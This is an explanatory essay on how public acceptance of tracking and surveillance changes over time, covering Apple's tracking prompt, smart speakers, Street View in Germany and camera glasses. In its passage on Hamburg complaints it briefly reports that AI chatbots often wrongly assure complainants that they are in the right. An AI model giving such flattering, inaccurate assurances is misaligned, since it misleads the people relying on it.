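In April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking a user's activity across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt covers tracking for advertising in general, and apps need a separate permission to use a phone's location. The prompt is a useful large-scale test of whether people will refuse tracking by companies, because saying no takes a single tap. Previously, apps could track users who had not opted out (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026, *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*). People tend to stick with the default, so consent is higher under opt-out rules, according to *Economic Impact of Opt in versus Opt out Requirements for Personal Data*. High rates of tracking before 2021 therefore showed little about what people wanted.

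In the first 12 days, only 4% of American users of the new software and 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking, according to figures from the analytics company Flurry reported in Engadget's *Only 4 percent of US iPhone users have agreed to app tracking*. In a survey a few months earlier, 59% of American iPhone and iPad users had said they would agree to tracking that apps needed to "deliver relevant content", according to eMarketer's *New data suggests iOS users are opting in to tracking much less*. Researchers often find that people claim to care about privacy and then give their data away, but here people said they would allow tracking and then mostly didn't. However, the survey had described tracking in flattering terms, and many apps had not yet shown the prompt. Lundell's *iOS 14 Opt-in Rate* explains that Flurry measured consent both across all apps and across only those that had shown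 the prompt.

Adjust, which sells analytics to app marketers, counts only people who saw the prompt, so its rates are higher. Its first-quarter figures come from reports by MediaPost, Business Wire and PPC Land, and its second-quarter figures come from Adjust itself. AppsFlyer, a competitor, publishes even higher figures. Moburst's *IDFA in 2026* lists them alongside Adjust's.

| Share allowing tracking | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
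|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust, first quarter (May in 2021) | 16% | 25% | 29% | no data | 35% | 38% |
| Adjust, second quarter | no data | no data | 34% | 34.5% | 35% | no data |
| AppsFlyer | 40% | no data | no data | no data | 50% | no data |

All three series rise, but by different amounts. Adjust's figure rises five points between the first and second quarters of 2023 and then barely changes for two years, which suggests that the mix of apps or the counting method changed. Consent has probably grown since 2021, mostly in the first two years. Even in 2026, by Adjust's count, 62% of people who saw the prompt refused.

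Adjust's press release attributes the increase to growing trust. Its analysis also mentions better-designed prompts, and differences between types of app support that explanation. Between early 2025 and early 2026, consent rose from 18% to 26% in publishers' apps but fell from 35% to 34% in shopping apps, which is hard to explain by a general change in attitudes to tracking.

The count may also exaggerate the trend. iPhone owners can block all apps from asking to track them, and Adjust's figures leave out people who do. Suppose 16 of 100 users say yes and 84 say no. If 40 of the refusers then block all requests, the rate rises to 27% (16 of 60) although nobody has changed their mind. For the rate to reach 38%, 58 of the 84 would have to block requests, so blocking is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

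Most people who had put up with tracking for years refused it once a prompt made that easy, so most of them had probably not concluded that it was harmless. Their refusals don't show whether they had been resigned to tracking or had not been paying attention to it, because the prompt both reminded them of it and let them stop it. Distinguishing the two requires following the same people over time.

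### Ten years with the same phone users

In *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and asked them the same questions again in 2017, 2020 and 2023. The participants were 19 to 54 years old at the start and included a farmer, a programmer, two hairdressers and a lecturer. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Twenty-five people completed all four rounds, and 20 of those went through the same three stages.

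At first, users accepted requests for data because the phone seemed to need the data to work. A chef said in 2014 that of course apps needed his location, "otherwise what's the point of using maps?" The few who felt uneasy usually agreed anyway. An accountant didn't want to give a banking app a verification code, but he couldn't withdraw money without it.

Between 2014 and 2020 most participants became wary, usually because they saw signs of tracking. A designer looked at fishing gear in one app and a minute later found another app recommending fishing rods. Phones had also begun to show a light when an app was recording, and to keep logs of what each app had accessed. A few people had worse experiences, including a teacher who learned that someone had used her identity to take out a mortgage. In response, 16 participants held back from expressing themselves publicly on the platforms, 13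 tried to confuse the recommendation systems (one kept deleting and reinstalling the video app Douyin), and about two-thirds tightened their phone's settings, for example by letting apps see their location only while in use.

By 2023, most of them were more worried than ever but had largely stopped trying to protect their privacy. AI assistants had made them feel that a system could work out who they were from small pieces of data. The chef, by now a barber, tried typing his questions to an AI instead of speaking them, but soon gave up because he thought one fewer voice message made no difference. The farmer listed everything he would have to watch, from location settings to accidental taps on recommendations, and called it exhausting.

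Later tracking also changed how people saw the permissions they had already given. Someone who let an app use their location in 2014 thought they were getting a working map, but years later saw that permission as one of the ways companies had built a profile of them. One man said in 2020 that he had had no idea how much he was giving away and had since turned off every permission he could. Meng and colleagues call this process "cumulative infrastructure exposure": new kinds of data collection add to old ones, visible effects such as targeted ads reveal the connections, and people then reassess what they agreed to long before. Shoppers in Turow's 2015 survey similarly reassessed a supermarket deal within a single phone call, backing out after they heard what the store would infer. A survey in China in 2014 would have recorded real acceptance of location access, but people were accepting it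 for a working map.

Five of the 25 took other paths. The teacher, the accountant and a student were still actively protecting their data in 2023, and the accountant said the effort often left him feeling close to a breakdown. The programmer had considered the problem unsolvable from the start. One woman expressed no concern about privacy in any of the four interviews, and explained that she needed to be visible online to earn a living.

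Twenty of the 25 participants (80%) went through all three stages, but this result may not hold for people in general. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 61% to 91%, and the researchers instead found participants through their own contacts and referrals. Six people dropped out, so the share of the original 31 who went through all three stages could be anywhere from 65% to 84%, though the researchers later reached four of the six, who described much the same pattern. Talking about privacy every three years may also have made participants more worried. Finally, the researchers worked out the stages from the same interviews that they then sorted into them, so the 80% describes this group but doesn't test the theory on new people.

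The last stage is the hardest to generalize to other countries. Chinese users depend on a few "super apps" that combine messaging, payments, transport and identity checks, so leaving one is far harder than deleting Foursquare was. Meng and colleagues think this dependence strongly shaped users' feeling that they had no way out, but see no clear sign that it affected the early acceptance or the reaction to targeted ads. They had no comparison group outside China to check this. The definition of the last stage also mentions newer technologies such as AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused people to give up or merely arrived as they were tiring.

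Even a panel this small can show how one person changed. One participant, a driver, did nothing to protect his data in 2014 because he saw no problem with phones collecting it. By 2020 he was switching off important permissions. In 2023 he was back to doing "basically nothing", this time because he thought the problem "cannot be solved at all". A study that recorded only his behavior would have suggested a brief scare followed by a return to normal.

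## Smart speakers: microphones in the home

A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo, Google Home or Apple's HomePod, is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. People use it to play music, ask questions and control household gadgets by voice. Amazon began selling the Echo in late 2014. Google Latitude showed users' locations to friends they had chosen, but a smart speaker sends a company what people say. It can also pick up the voices of guests and children who never agreed to this.

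The microphones run whenever the speaker has power and isn't muted. A small program inside the device compares the last second or so of sound with the pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa", and discards whatever doesn't match. When it finds a match, the speaker normally starts recording and sends the audio to the company's servers. Larger programs there turn the speech into text, work out what the person wants and send back a reply. The company may then keep the recording. The microphones are therefore "always listening", but a speaker that works as intended sends out only what people say around and after the wake word.

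Smart speakers sometimes miss the wake word or mistake other sounds for it. Their software scores how closely each sound resembles the wake word and starts recording when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is high, owners have to repeat themselves, and if it is low, a similar-sounding phrase in a conversation or a TV show can set off a recording. Even if each speaker recorded by accident only once a week, 20 million speakers would send companies nearly three million accidental recordings a day.

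### Ownership leveled off while worry grew

The table shows how many Americans own a smart speaker and how many owners agree that it bothers them that their speaker is always listening. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) provides the ownership figures for people aged 12 and over. NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (2022) provides the figures for adults and for owners who are bothered.

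| Year | People 12 and over who own one | Adults who own one | Adult owners bothered by constant listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 16% | 38% |
| 2018 | 18% | 18% | no data |
| 2019 | 23% | 21% | no data |
| 2020 | 27% | 27% | no data |
| 2021 | 33% | 32% | no data |
| 2022 | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| 2023 | 36% | no data | no data |
| 2024 | 34% | no data | no data |
| 2025 | 35% | no data | no data |
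| 2026 | 39% | no data | no data |

The two ownership figures for 2017 can't both describe the same moment, because teenagers are too small a group to lower the figure from 16% to 7%. The 16% figure probably dates from late in the year, when sales were growing fast. From 2018 on, the two series agree closely.

Growth leveled off in 2022, and ownership stayed between 34% and 36% for four years before rising to 39% in January 2026. That rise may be partly noise. Half of the 2026 sample came from an opt-in source, and a month later Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) put ownership at 35% of adults. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) gives a much higher figure, one-half, but it counts households with internet access instead of individuals and includes speakers with screens.

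While ownership grew, the share of owners who said constant listening bothered them rose from 38% to 47%. The share who worried about hackers rose from 48% to 52%, but the share who worried about the government listening to private conversations fell from 48% to 43%. In 2022, 58% said they trusted the manufacturers to keep their information secure.

Owners who were bothered made up between 3% and 6% of all adults in 2017, depending on which ownership figure is right, and about 16% in 2022 (47% of the 35% who owned a smart speaker). Perhaps no owner had changed their mind. The first buyers of a gadget tend to be enthusiasts, and if the 2017 owners had kept the same opinions, the share of owners who were bothered would still have reached 47% as long as about half of the later buyers were bothered.

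The worry did not stop people from using their speakers. In 2022, 44% of owners said they used theirs more than in the first month, and 21% said less. The average owner asked for 12.4 different kinds of task in a typical week, up from 7.5 in 2017, and 86% agreed that smart speakers made life more convenient. These figures exclude people who had got rid of their speakers. In Britain, most participants in *Smart speakers research*, by the communications regulator Ofcom, were positive about the devices. Their most common complaint was that the speaker didn't respond to a command or did the wrong thing.

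Pew Research Center surveyed Americans about smart speakers in June 2019, when a quarter of adults had one. In *5 things to know about Americans and their smart speakers*, it reported that 54% of owners were very or somewhat concerned about how much personal data the device collected. Pew also asked one group of owners whether they wanted their speaker to get better at taking their interests into account, and 58% said no. It asked a second group the same question but warned that this might mean collecting more personal information, and 66% said no. The warning made less difference than the one in Turow's supermarket survey, mainly because most owners didn't want the feature even without the warning.

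In another Pew survey, 49% of Americans said it was unacceptable for smart speaker makers to share customers' audio with law enforcement to help criminal investigations, while 25% said it was acceptable. By comparison, 49% accepted the government collecting data on all Americans to assess terrorist threats. That appears to be far broader surveillance, though it doesn't involve recordings from people's homes.

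### People who never bought one

In 2022, 51% of adults without a smart speaker gave constant listening as a reason for not having one, and 50% gave the risk of hackers. Since non-owners were 65% of adults, about a third of all adults cited constant listening, twice as many as the 16% who had a speaker and were bothered that it was always listening. People could choose more than one reason, so these figures don't show how many would have bought a speaker if it had listened only at the press of a button.

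Between 2017 and 2022, despite advertising and bad publicity, there was little change in the share of adults who had no smart speaker and said they were not at all likely to buy one in the next six months. It was between 39% and 43% of all adults in 2017 and about 40% in 2022. Among non-owners alone, the share rose from 46% to 62%, because the keenest non-owners of 2017 had bought a speaker by 2022 and left the group.

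That may be why growth stopped at a little over a third of the population, though privacy is only one possible reason. Another is that phones can do most of what a smart speaker does. In 2022, 62% of adults used a voice assistant on some device and 35% owned a speaker, so at least 27% of adults, or about four in ten non-owners, used an assistant without owning a speaker. Some people who avoided smart speakers because they were always listening may have carried a phone that listened for its own wake word. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments will fall by 6% in 2026. It lists competition from phones, weak demand, few new features and people keeping old speakers for longer as reasons, but does not list privacy.

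### Did the scandals reduce use?

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to recordings of Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant, to correct its mistakes. Few customers knew that people might hear them. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 recordings from a contractor for Google, and in 153 of them nobody had clearly said the wake phrase. The Guardian reported later that month that contractors for Apple regularly heard medical details and couples having sex. Apple suspended the reviews, apologized and resumed them only for users who opted in. Amazon continued its reviews but let customers opt out.

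By Edison's count, ownership rose from 21% of adults in early 2019 to 27% in early 2020. A telephone survey in National Public Media's *Smart Audio Report* (2020) found 24% at the turn of the year, and households that had speakers owned an average of 2.6, up from 2.3 a year earlier. These surveys differ by several points, so they could easily miss a small fall. A loss of trust would probably show up in sales before it showed up in ownership, because owners save no money by throwing a speaker away and still count as owners if they start muting the microphone.

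In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had broken a federal rule on children's privacy by keeping children's voice and location data for years, using it for its own purposes and stopping parents from having it deleted. The Justice Department announced that Amazon had agreed to a $25 million civil penalty, and the proposed court order required the company to delete inactive child accounts. Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law. Smart speaker ownership went from 36% in 2023 to 34% in 2024 and back to 35% in 2025. A two-point dip is within the normal error of such surveys, so it is weak evidence that the case discouraged people from owning the devices.

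Lawsuits over false triggers took longer. In January 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a claim that its assistant, Siri, had recorded private conversations without a wake phrase. Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims a year later. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Smart speaker ownership rose by four percentage points in the year after Apple's settlement, but this is weak evidence about Apple because the case also covered iPhones and other devices.

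Amazon then removed one of the few technical protections available. On March 28, 2025, it ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that let an Echo process commands on the device instead of sending the audio to Amazon's servers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Amazon told customers its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its servers. Owners could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, but the audio would go to Amazon either way.

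Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had chosen the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting, according to KIRO 7, though nearly half of US smart speaker owners had said that constant listening bothered them. The low figure is weak evidence that few users objected, because most of the users Amazon counted may have been unable to choose the setting. It worked on only three models, and only in the United States with the device set to English. Others didn't know about it. In *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, the blogger Tsai describes having an Echo that supported the setting but learning of it only when Amazon was about to remove it. Even with the setting on, Alexa still sent some audio to the cloud, such as for calls and messages.

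By contrast, 62% of people still refused Apple's on-screen tracking prompt in 2026. The two choices differ in what they protect and what people give up, but such a large gap probably reflects how easily people could find each choice more than how much they cared. Amazon never asked every Echo owner a similar question, so nobody knows how many would have kept their recordings at home. Ownership did not fall after this change either.

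The scandals changed what some companies did with recordings, through embarrassment, regulators and courts, without any visible loss of customers.

### Ten households under constant surveillance

Surveys of speaker owners show that people keep a device that bothers them, but not how they live with it. A Finnish experiment from before smart speakers went on sale followed people under much heavier surveillance. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households. They also logged what the residents did on computers, wireless networks, smartphones, TVs and DVD players, and when they used store loyalty cards.

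Twelve people took part, five women and seven men. Most were in their twenties, half were students and one was 60, according to CNN. The equipment was also a media center with a TV and Wi-Fi, so participants benefited from having it. They filled in a questionnaire every month for a year, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

Aalto University reported in *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* that the system caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one participant. Participants particularly disliked being filmed naked or having sex, and they missed being able to be alone at home. To the researchers' surprise, the logging of computer use disturbed people as much as the cameras did, partly because it took away the anonymity of their conversations. Many feared that someone would make the recordings public or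 edit them to misrepresent what had happened. Participants least wanted the authorities, friends or employers to see the recordings. Their answers to a standard questionnaire showed no harm to mental health comparable to depression or alcoholism.

Eleven of the 12 participants began to hide things. Some gave up a favorite activity, or did it out of the sensors' range or away from home, and some went to internet cafés to search the web. Their reactions leveled off after about three months, and 10 of the 12 eventually said they had got used to the lack of privacy. One household found the surveillance unbearable and quit at six months.

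Of the 12 people, 11 hid things and 10 got used to the system, so at least nine did both. They had got used to surveillance that no longer captured some of what they most wanted to keep private, which is evidence against CNN's conclusion that "privacy, it turns out, may not be so valuable after all." Oulasvirta and colleagues also attribute the leveling-off to the ways people regulated their own privacy. Oulasvirta added that these new routines made the home "fragile", because an unexpected social event could disrupt them. For example, a person who undresses only in the one room without a camera can feel at ease until a guest needs to sleep there.

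The result of 10 out of 12 therefore mixes two kinds of getting used to surveillance. Some people may have come to mind the cameras less, while others may have minded as much as ever but arranged their lives so that the cameras caught less. To separate the two, researchers would have to remove the places where people could avoid the cameras and see whether the anger came back, which would be hard to justify ethically.

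The paper covers only the first six months, so it doesn't show whether people stayed accustomed for the whole year. The sample is also so small that, even if the twelve participants had been chosen at random, 10 out of 12 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 52% to 98%. They had instead answered an internet advertisement for a surveillance study, which the most private people would have ignored. The participants also knew who was watching and why, and Oulasvirta told CNN that just giving people this information made surveillance feel less threatening. By contrast, most people who bought a smart speaker in early 2019 didn't know that a stranger might listen to their recordings.

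### Which uses of household data people accept

People in Helsinki worried about being recorded and about who might see the recordings. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such details matter. *Contextual integrity* is the theory that privacy means information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting. A patient's records, for example, may go to a doctor but not to the patient's boss. The theory describes each movement of information, or flow, by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the condition on which it moves.

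The researchers combined eight devices, including a voice assistant such as the Echo, with lists of recipients, kinds of information and conditions for sharing it. They removed combinations that made little sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, which left 3,840 information flows. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate 82 flows each from −2 (completely unacceptable) to +2 (completely acceptable). After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had answers from 1,731 American adults.

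Most flows got negative ratings. The clearest exception was information shared with the owner's consent, which averaged a positive score for every recipient (0.58 to 1.38). People also tended to accept sharing with immediate family and sharing in an emergency. Advertising (−1.51 to −1.24) and indefinite storage (−1.53 to −0.87) scored lowest, below flows with no condition attached. A privacy policy that permitted the flow helped a little, but the average stayed negative for nearly every recipient. As one respondent noticed, though, customers can "consent" by ticking a box under a policy they haven't read.

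These norms fit the speaker scandals fairly well. The FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings for years, and indefinite storage was one of the two conditions that people liked least. Owners had not knowingly agreed to share their recordings with the people who reviewed them in 2019. Someone can accept sending Amazon a question to get an answer and still object to what Amazon does with the recording afterward.

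Apthorpe and colleagues also speculate that exposure to a device shapes the norms by making its data flows more acceptable. Power meters, fitness trackers and thermostats had the least negative scores, while refrigerators, security cameras and door locks had the most negative. The researchers suggest that people had seen more of the first group, but say that testing the idea would take repeated surveys over time.

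The 36% of respondents who owned a smart home device generally gave slightly higher scores than non-owners, which gives the guess some support. But the largest difference was 0.17 on a scale spanning four points, and no condition moved from unacceptable to acceptable among owners. People who minded less may also have been more willing to buy such devices. Another explanation is that the devices differ, since even a familiar camera or door lock can reveal more about a household than a power meter. The device also mattered much less than the recipient and the condition. Average scores ranged only from −0.87 to −0.23 across pairs of a device and a kind of information, but from −1.53 to 1.38 across pairs of a recipient and a condition.

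Smart speakers are a difficult case for the idea that people come to accept technology as it becomes familiar. Between 2017 and 2022, they went from a novelty to a device owned by a third of Americans, and owners became more likely to say that the listening bothered them. Individual owners may still have grown more comfortable over time, while more reluctant buyers raised the average level of discomfort. Nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before they bought a speaker and after several years of using it.

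## Street View in Germany and camera glasses: withdrawn, then brought back

Smart speakers stayed on sale through every scandal about their recordings. Public hostility did more damage to Google's Street View in Germany and to Google Glass, a small computer worn like a pair of glasses. Google stopped taking Street View pictures in Germany in 2011 and stopped selling Glass to the public in 2015. Google added new German pictures to Street View in 2023, and by then camera glasses were back on sale from Meta and the eyewear brand Ray-Ban.

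Street View lets people look around a street online. Cars with cameras on tall mounts photograph the street, and Google joins the pictures into panoramas. Street View shows every house the cars pass unless somebody objects, whereas Google Latitude showed only people who had signed up.

### The dispute of 2010

Google opened talks with the data protection authority in Hamburg, where it has its German office, in June 2008 and sent out its first cars that August. Street View did not open in Germany until November 2010. A Google executive said similar talks in France had taken a week, according to Deutsche Welle's *Street View* (2010). Germany's foreign minister and consumer affairs minister both promised to do everything they could to stop Google, but Chancellor Angela Merkel said she would leave her house visible. The Bavarian town of Oberstaufen baked Google a cake, and its tourist office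 later received hundreds of calls and messages from people who had discovered the town on Street View.

People objected to the photographs and also to the data Google's cars had collected from open Wi-Fi networks, including email addresses and passwords. Google called the collection a mistake. German authorities were still investigating it when Street View opened.

In July 2010 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, adopted a draft law on online street panoramas. Under the draft, companies would have to make people and license plates unidentifiable and announce both the photography and the publication in advance (Moos, *Germany*, 2010). Hamburg's regulator (HmbBfDI) set similar conditions. According to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), it required Google to obscure faces and license plates, and also private property if the people concerned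 objected. Google gave residents eight weeks, until October 15, to object before the pictures went online.

In the first 20 cities, 244,237 of 8,458,084 households objected, or 2.89%. Two-thirds of the objections came through an online form. The blogger Beckedahl pointed out in *Zahl des Tages* ("number of the day") that Google had given no figure for the rest of the country, where he expected homeowners to be more eager to object. Johannes Caspar, then head of the Hamburg authority, accused Google of downplaying the number. He calculated that the same rate nationwide would mean well over a million objections, according to a news report that one of Beckedahl's readers quoted.

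The 2.89% figure understates how much of the cities was blurred. A single tenant could have the front of a building obscured, so one objection might hide the homes of many neighbors who had not objected. If households decided independently, a building with ten apartments had about a 25% chance of containing at least one objector (1 − 0.9711¹⁰). 9to5Google (2023) probably exaggerates in describing the German pictures as so heavily blurred that they were of little use, because by the same calculation a building needed 24 apartments to have an even chance of containing an objector.

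It probably also understates how many people minded. Residents had to hear about the deadline, find the form and give Google their details. Google never asked every German household with a one-tap question like Apple's tracking prompt. One of Beckedahl's readers wrote that the amount of data Google wanted had put them off objecting.

### New pictures after thirteen years

Google suspended its Street View photography in Germany in 2011, although Deutsche Welle had expected the service to spread to the rest of the country because Google had already photographed nearly every city and village. The suspension was voluntary and followed an outcry from privacy advocates and opposition from regulators, according to a Bloomberg report that Slashdot's *Google Street View To Post First New Pictures From Germany* reposted.

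The old pictures stayed online and became less useful every year. For example, they did not show Hamburg's Elbphilharmonie concert hall, which opened in 2017 (HmbBfDI, 2024). This made the service worse for everyone who used it, including people in the 97% of households that had never objected.

Google's cars began taking new Street View pictures on June 22, 2023. On July 25, Google removed every old German panorama and began publishing pictures from 2022 and 2023, starting with the 20 largest cities. Objections to the old pictures did not apply to the new ones, so people who still wanted their house hidden had to ask again, according to the press release *Nach Aktualisierung der Aufnahmen gelten die alten Widersprüche nicht mehr* (2024).

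HmbBfDI said there was no critical debate comparable to that of 2010. It thought this might be a sign that Germans' attitudes to digital technology had changed, but added that the number of objections was far higher than in other countries. It did not give the number, and neither the regulator nor Google appears to have published it since.

| | 2010 launch | 2023 relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and license plates | Google blurs them | Google blurs them |
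| Private homes | Google blurs them on request, even before publication | Google blurs them on request, even before publication |
| Rules | Settled after a long public dispute | Agreed early with the regulator |
| German street pictures already online | Almost none | Pictures from 2008 to 2010 |
| Objections | 244,237 in 20 cities before launch | No published figure, but far more than in other countries |

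Google also offered blurring and the right to object in 2010, so these can't by themselves explain the calmer reception in 2023. The timing had changed. In 2010 people argued about whether Google should be allowed to publish the pictures at all, and the company offered the advance opt-out only after months of pressure. In 2023 the rules were ready before the pictures appeared, and the regulator had told Google to mention the right to object in its publicity. HmbBfDI credits this early cooperation with protecting people's rights. It may also have limited the dispute, since anyone who disliked the pictures could fill in a form instead of calling for a ban.

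The outdated pictures gave people a reason to want the update, and Germans had had thirteen years to find out whether having their street online did them any harm. Google reported that 91% of respondents in its own survey before the relaunch rated Street View positively. That rating concerns the service as a whole, so some of those respondents may still have wanted their own house hidden.

One of Beckedahl's readers suggested in 2010 that the problem might solve itself, because the stuffy homeowners outside the big cities could be dead by the time Street View reached their villages. Generational turnover can explain only part of the change, since most adults of 2010 were still alive in 2023. Deutsche Welle linked German hostility to memories of the Nazi regime and the East German secret police, and Google's privacy counsel said there had been almost no public debate in Denmark or the Netherlands.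 Those memories may explain why Germans object more than their neighbors do, but they don't explain why Germans argued so much less the second time.

The best evidence would be the number of households that objected in 2010 and did so again in 2023. If most of them did, the same minority still disliked the pictures and had simply stopped arguing in public. If few did, many people had either changed their minds or given up. With neither figure available, the relaunch is good evidence that the public dispute had faded and much weaker evidence that individual Germans had become comfortable with the pictures. (It also supplies one of the slower estimates of how fast acceptance shifts.)

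### What Germans still object to

In 2023 complaints to Hamburg's data protection regulator, HmbBfDI, rose by 17%, from 2,160 to 2,537, largely because of products from Meta and Google. Some people complained about how hard it was to object to Street View. When people objected by letter or email, Google often told them it couldn't match their address to a property and asked them to start again with the online form. The regulator made Google look up the addresses itself. In other cases Google received an objection but blurred the house poorly or not at all.

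Street View complaints then fell clearly in 2025, while complaints of all kinds reached a record of more than 4,200, according to HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026). The regulator attributes part of that record to AI chatbots, which help people write complaints and often wrongly assure them that they are in the right. Because complaining had become easier, the fall in Street View complaints is stronger evidence that concern had faded. But complaints were likely to fall anyway once people had dealt with the first batch of new pictures.

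People remained sensitive about pictures of themselves. One person photographed near their workplace complained that they were easy to recognize even with their face blurred, and that Google had been slow to obscure the rest of their body.

By 2026 strangers had got some houses blurred against the owners' wishes. Google cannot undo the blurring because it deletes the original pictures. Since July 28, 2026, it has required proof of address with each request to stop pranks, WinFuture's *Google Street View* (2026) reported. Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner explained in *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (2026) that an electricity bill with the name blacked out is enough. Objecting now takes more effort, so a fall in requests after that date would be weak evidence of a change in attitudes.

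Objections to aerial pictures have had some success. Google Earth combines photographs from different angles into three-dimensional views that can show whether a house has a pool or a conservatory. HmbBfDI considered these views lawful because they come from far away and show too little detail to reveal much about the residents' private lives. But on September 24, 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court barred Google from showing such images of one man's property, as Hesse (2026) reported in *Google Maps und Earth*. The judges found that the images exposed the owner's way of life, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Gericht verurteilt „heimliche Ausspähung“ von Häusern und Gärten*. A month later, a homeowners' association was advising other owners on how to object, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *So bekommen Sie Ihr Haus raus aus Google Maps* (2026).

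Caspar said after leaving office that no kind of data processing since Street View had met such broad resistance, although complaints from individuals had increased massively. In an interview quoted by GRC World Forums, he called Street View "rather a minor thing" compared with real-time face recognition. He thought people had seen the cars with their tall cameras as a symbol of something threatening. If he is right, the scale of the protest reflected how visible the technology was more than how much harm it could do. Dormandy's argument that digital surveillance gives few perceptible signs also supports this interpretation.

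### Google Glass and its successors

Google Glass was easy to notice. It looked odd, with a small display above the right eye and a camera beside it. The first buyers got it in 2013, for $1,500. Some bars and restaurants banned it because customers didn't want to be filmed, and its wearers became known as "Glassholes". Google announced in 2013 that it would not approve face recognition apps for the device. In January 2015 it stopped selling Glass to the public, but it sold versions to businesses for several more years.

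It is hard to say how much the fear of being filmed contributed to this failure. The price alone would have kept most people from buying Glass, and its appearance probably put off many who could afford it. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which went on sale in 2023, also had a camera, but they started at about $300 and looked much like ordinary Ray-Bans. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica have since sold millions of camera glasses. Price and appearance seem to have mattered a great deal to buyers, although the newer glasses could also do more, and smartphones had made people more used to cameras.

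These sales are weak evidence of how the people being filmed feel about the glasses. People who buy a smart speaker live with its microphone themselves, but camera glasses mostly record other people, who can't protest by not buying them. German residents could ask Google to blur their house, but passersby have no similar way to opt out before a stranger's glasses record them. They can ask the wearer to stop, or a bar can ban the glasses, but only if somebody notices them. Making the glasses look ordinary may therefore have reduced objections without making anyone more willing to be filmed.

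HmbBfDI has been examining the Ray-Ban Meta glasses since the summer of 2025, prompted by press coverage and information from the Irish regulator, which leads on Meta in Europe. It bought two pairs and tested them in its laboratory and everyday situations. One question was whether people nearby notice the small light that is meant to come on during recording. The microphones raise a similar problem because they can pick up other people's conversations. Forensic specialists took one pair apart and studied the data it sent, but most of it was encrypted, which limited what they could learn about its contents. When HmbBfDI described this work in March 2026, it had not reached a conclusion and expected to publish its findings later that year.

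Face recognition would make being filmed more serious, since it can identify a stranger from a picture. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a public face-search website and other online sources, and showed that they could find the names and home addresses of people they passed. The glasses did not come with face recognition, so a manufacturer's refusal to offer it, like Google's in 2013, would not have prevented this.

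### Who operates the system

*Invasive Yet Inevitable?* (Paik, Mays and colleagues, Boston University, 2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,587 Americans about face recognition, DNA collection and other ways of identifying or monitoring people's bodies. Respondents were more comfortable with public officials and airlines using the more invasive technologies for safety than with private companies or non-profits using data for research. When the operator stayed the same, they overwhelmingly preferred the less invasive method.

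The first result doesn't establish how much the operator mattered, because the purpose changed too. People may trust officials more than companies, or they may value safety more than research. A survey would need to ask about a company and a public body using the same technology for the same purpose to separate these explanations, much as Apthorpe's study of household devices varied such details separately.

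A single survey cannot show whether people were becoming more accepting, although Paik and colleagues present their findings as evidence about normalization. The survey does show why a question about "face recognition" in general can mislead. Someone who accepts a face scan at an airport has not agreed to let a stranger in a café look up their name, even if the software is the same.

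## Physical danger: nuclear power, modified food and driverless cars

After most disputes over privacy, the product stayed on sale with a few new settings. Fear of injury or disaster has sometimes had a larger effect. Opposition to nuclear power helped stop reactors in the United States and led Germany to close all of its reactors. Genetically modified food has been scarce in European shops for about 25 years. Driverless cars, however, are spreading, although most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in one.

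### What makes a danger acceptable

Research on acceptable risk began with a 1969 article in *Science*, in which the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out people's preferences from death statistics. For activities such as flying, hunting and skiing, he estimated how many people died per hour of exposure and compared this with the benefit, measured by what people spent on the activity or earned from it. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify about eight times the risk.

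The method assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with. Otway and Cohen (1975) criticized the relationships Starr had found in *Revealed Preferences*. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants considered half of the current risks too high and only 40% of them acceptable. Like using a supermarket loyalty card, living with a risk therefore does not prove that someone has consented to it.

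Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and whether people took it on voluntarily. The scales were so closely correlated that two dimensions captured most of the differences between items. Hazards high in *dread* frighten people on a gut level and could kill many at once. Hazards high in *unknown risk* are new, do their harm after a delay, and are poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed to them. Nuclear power scored extremely high on both dimensions.

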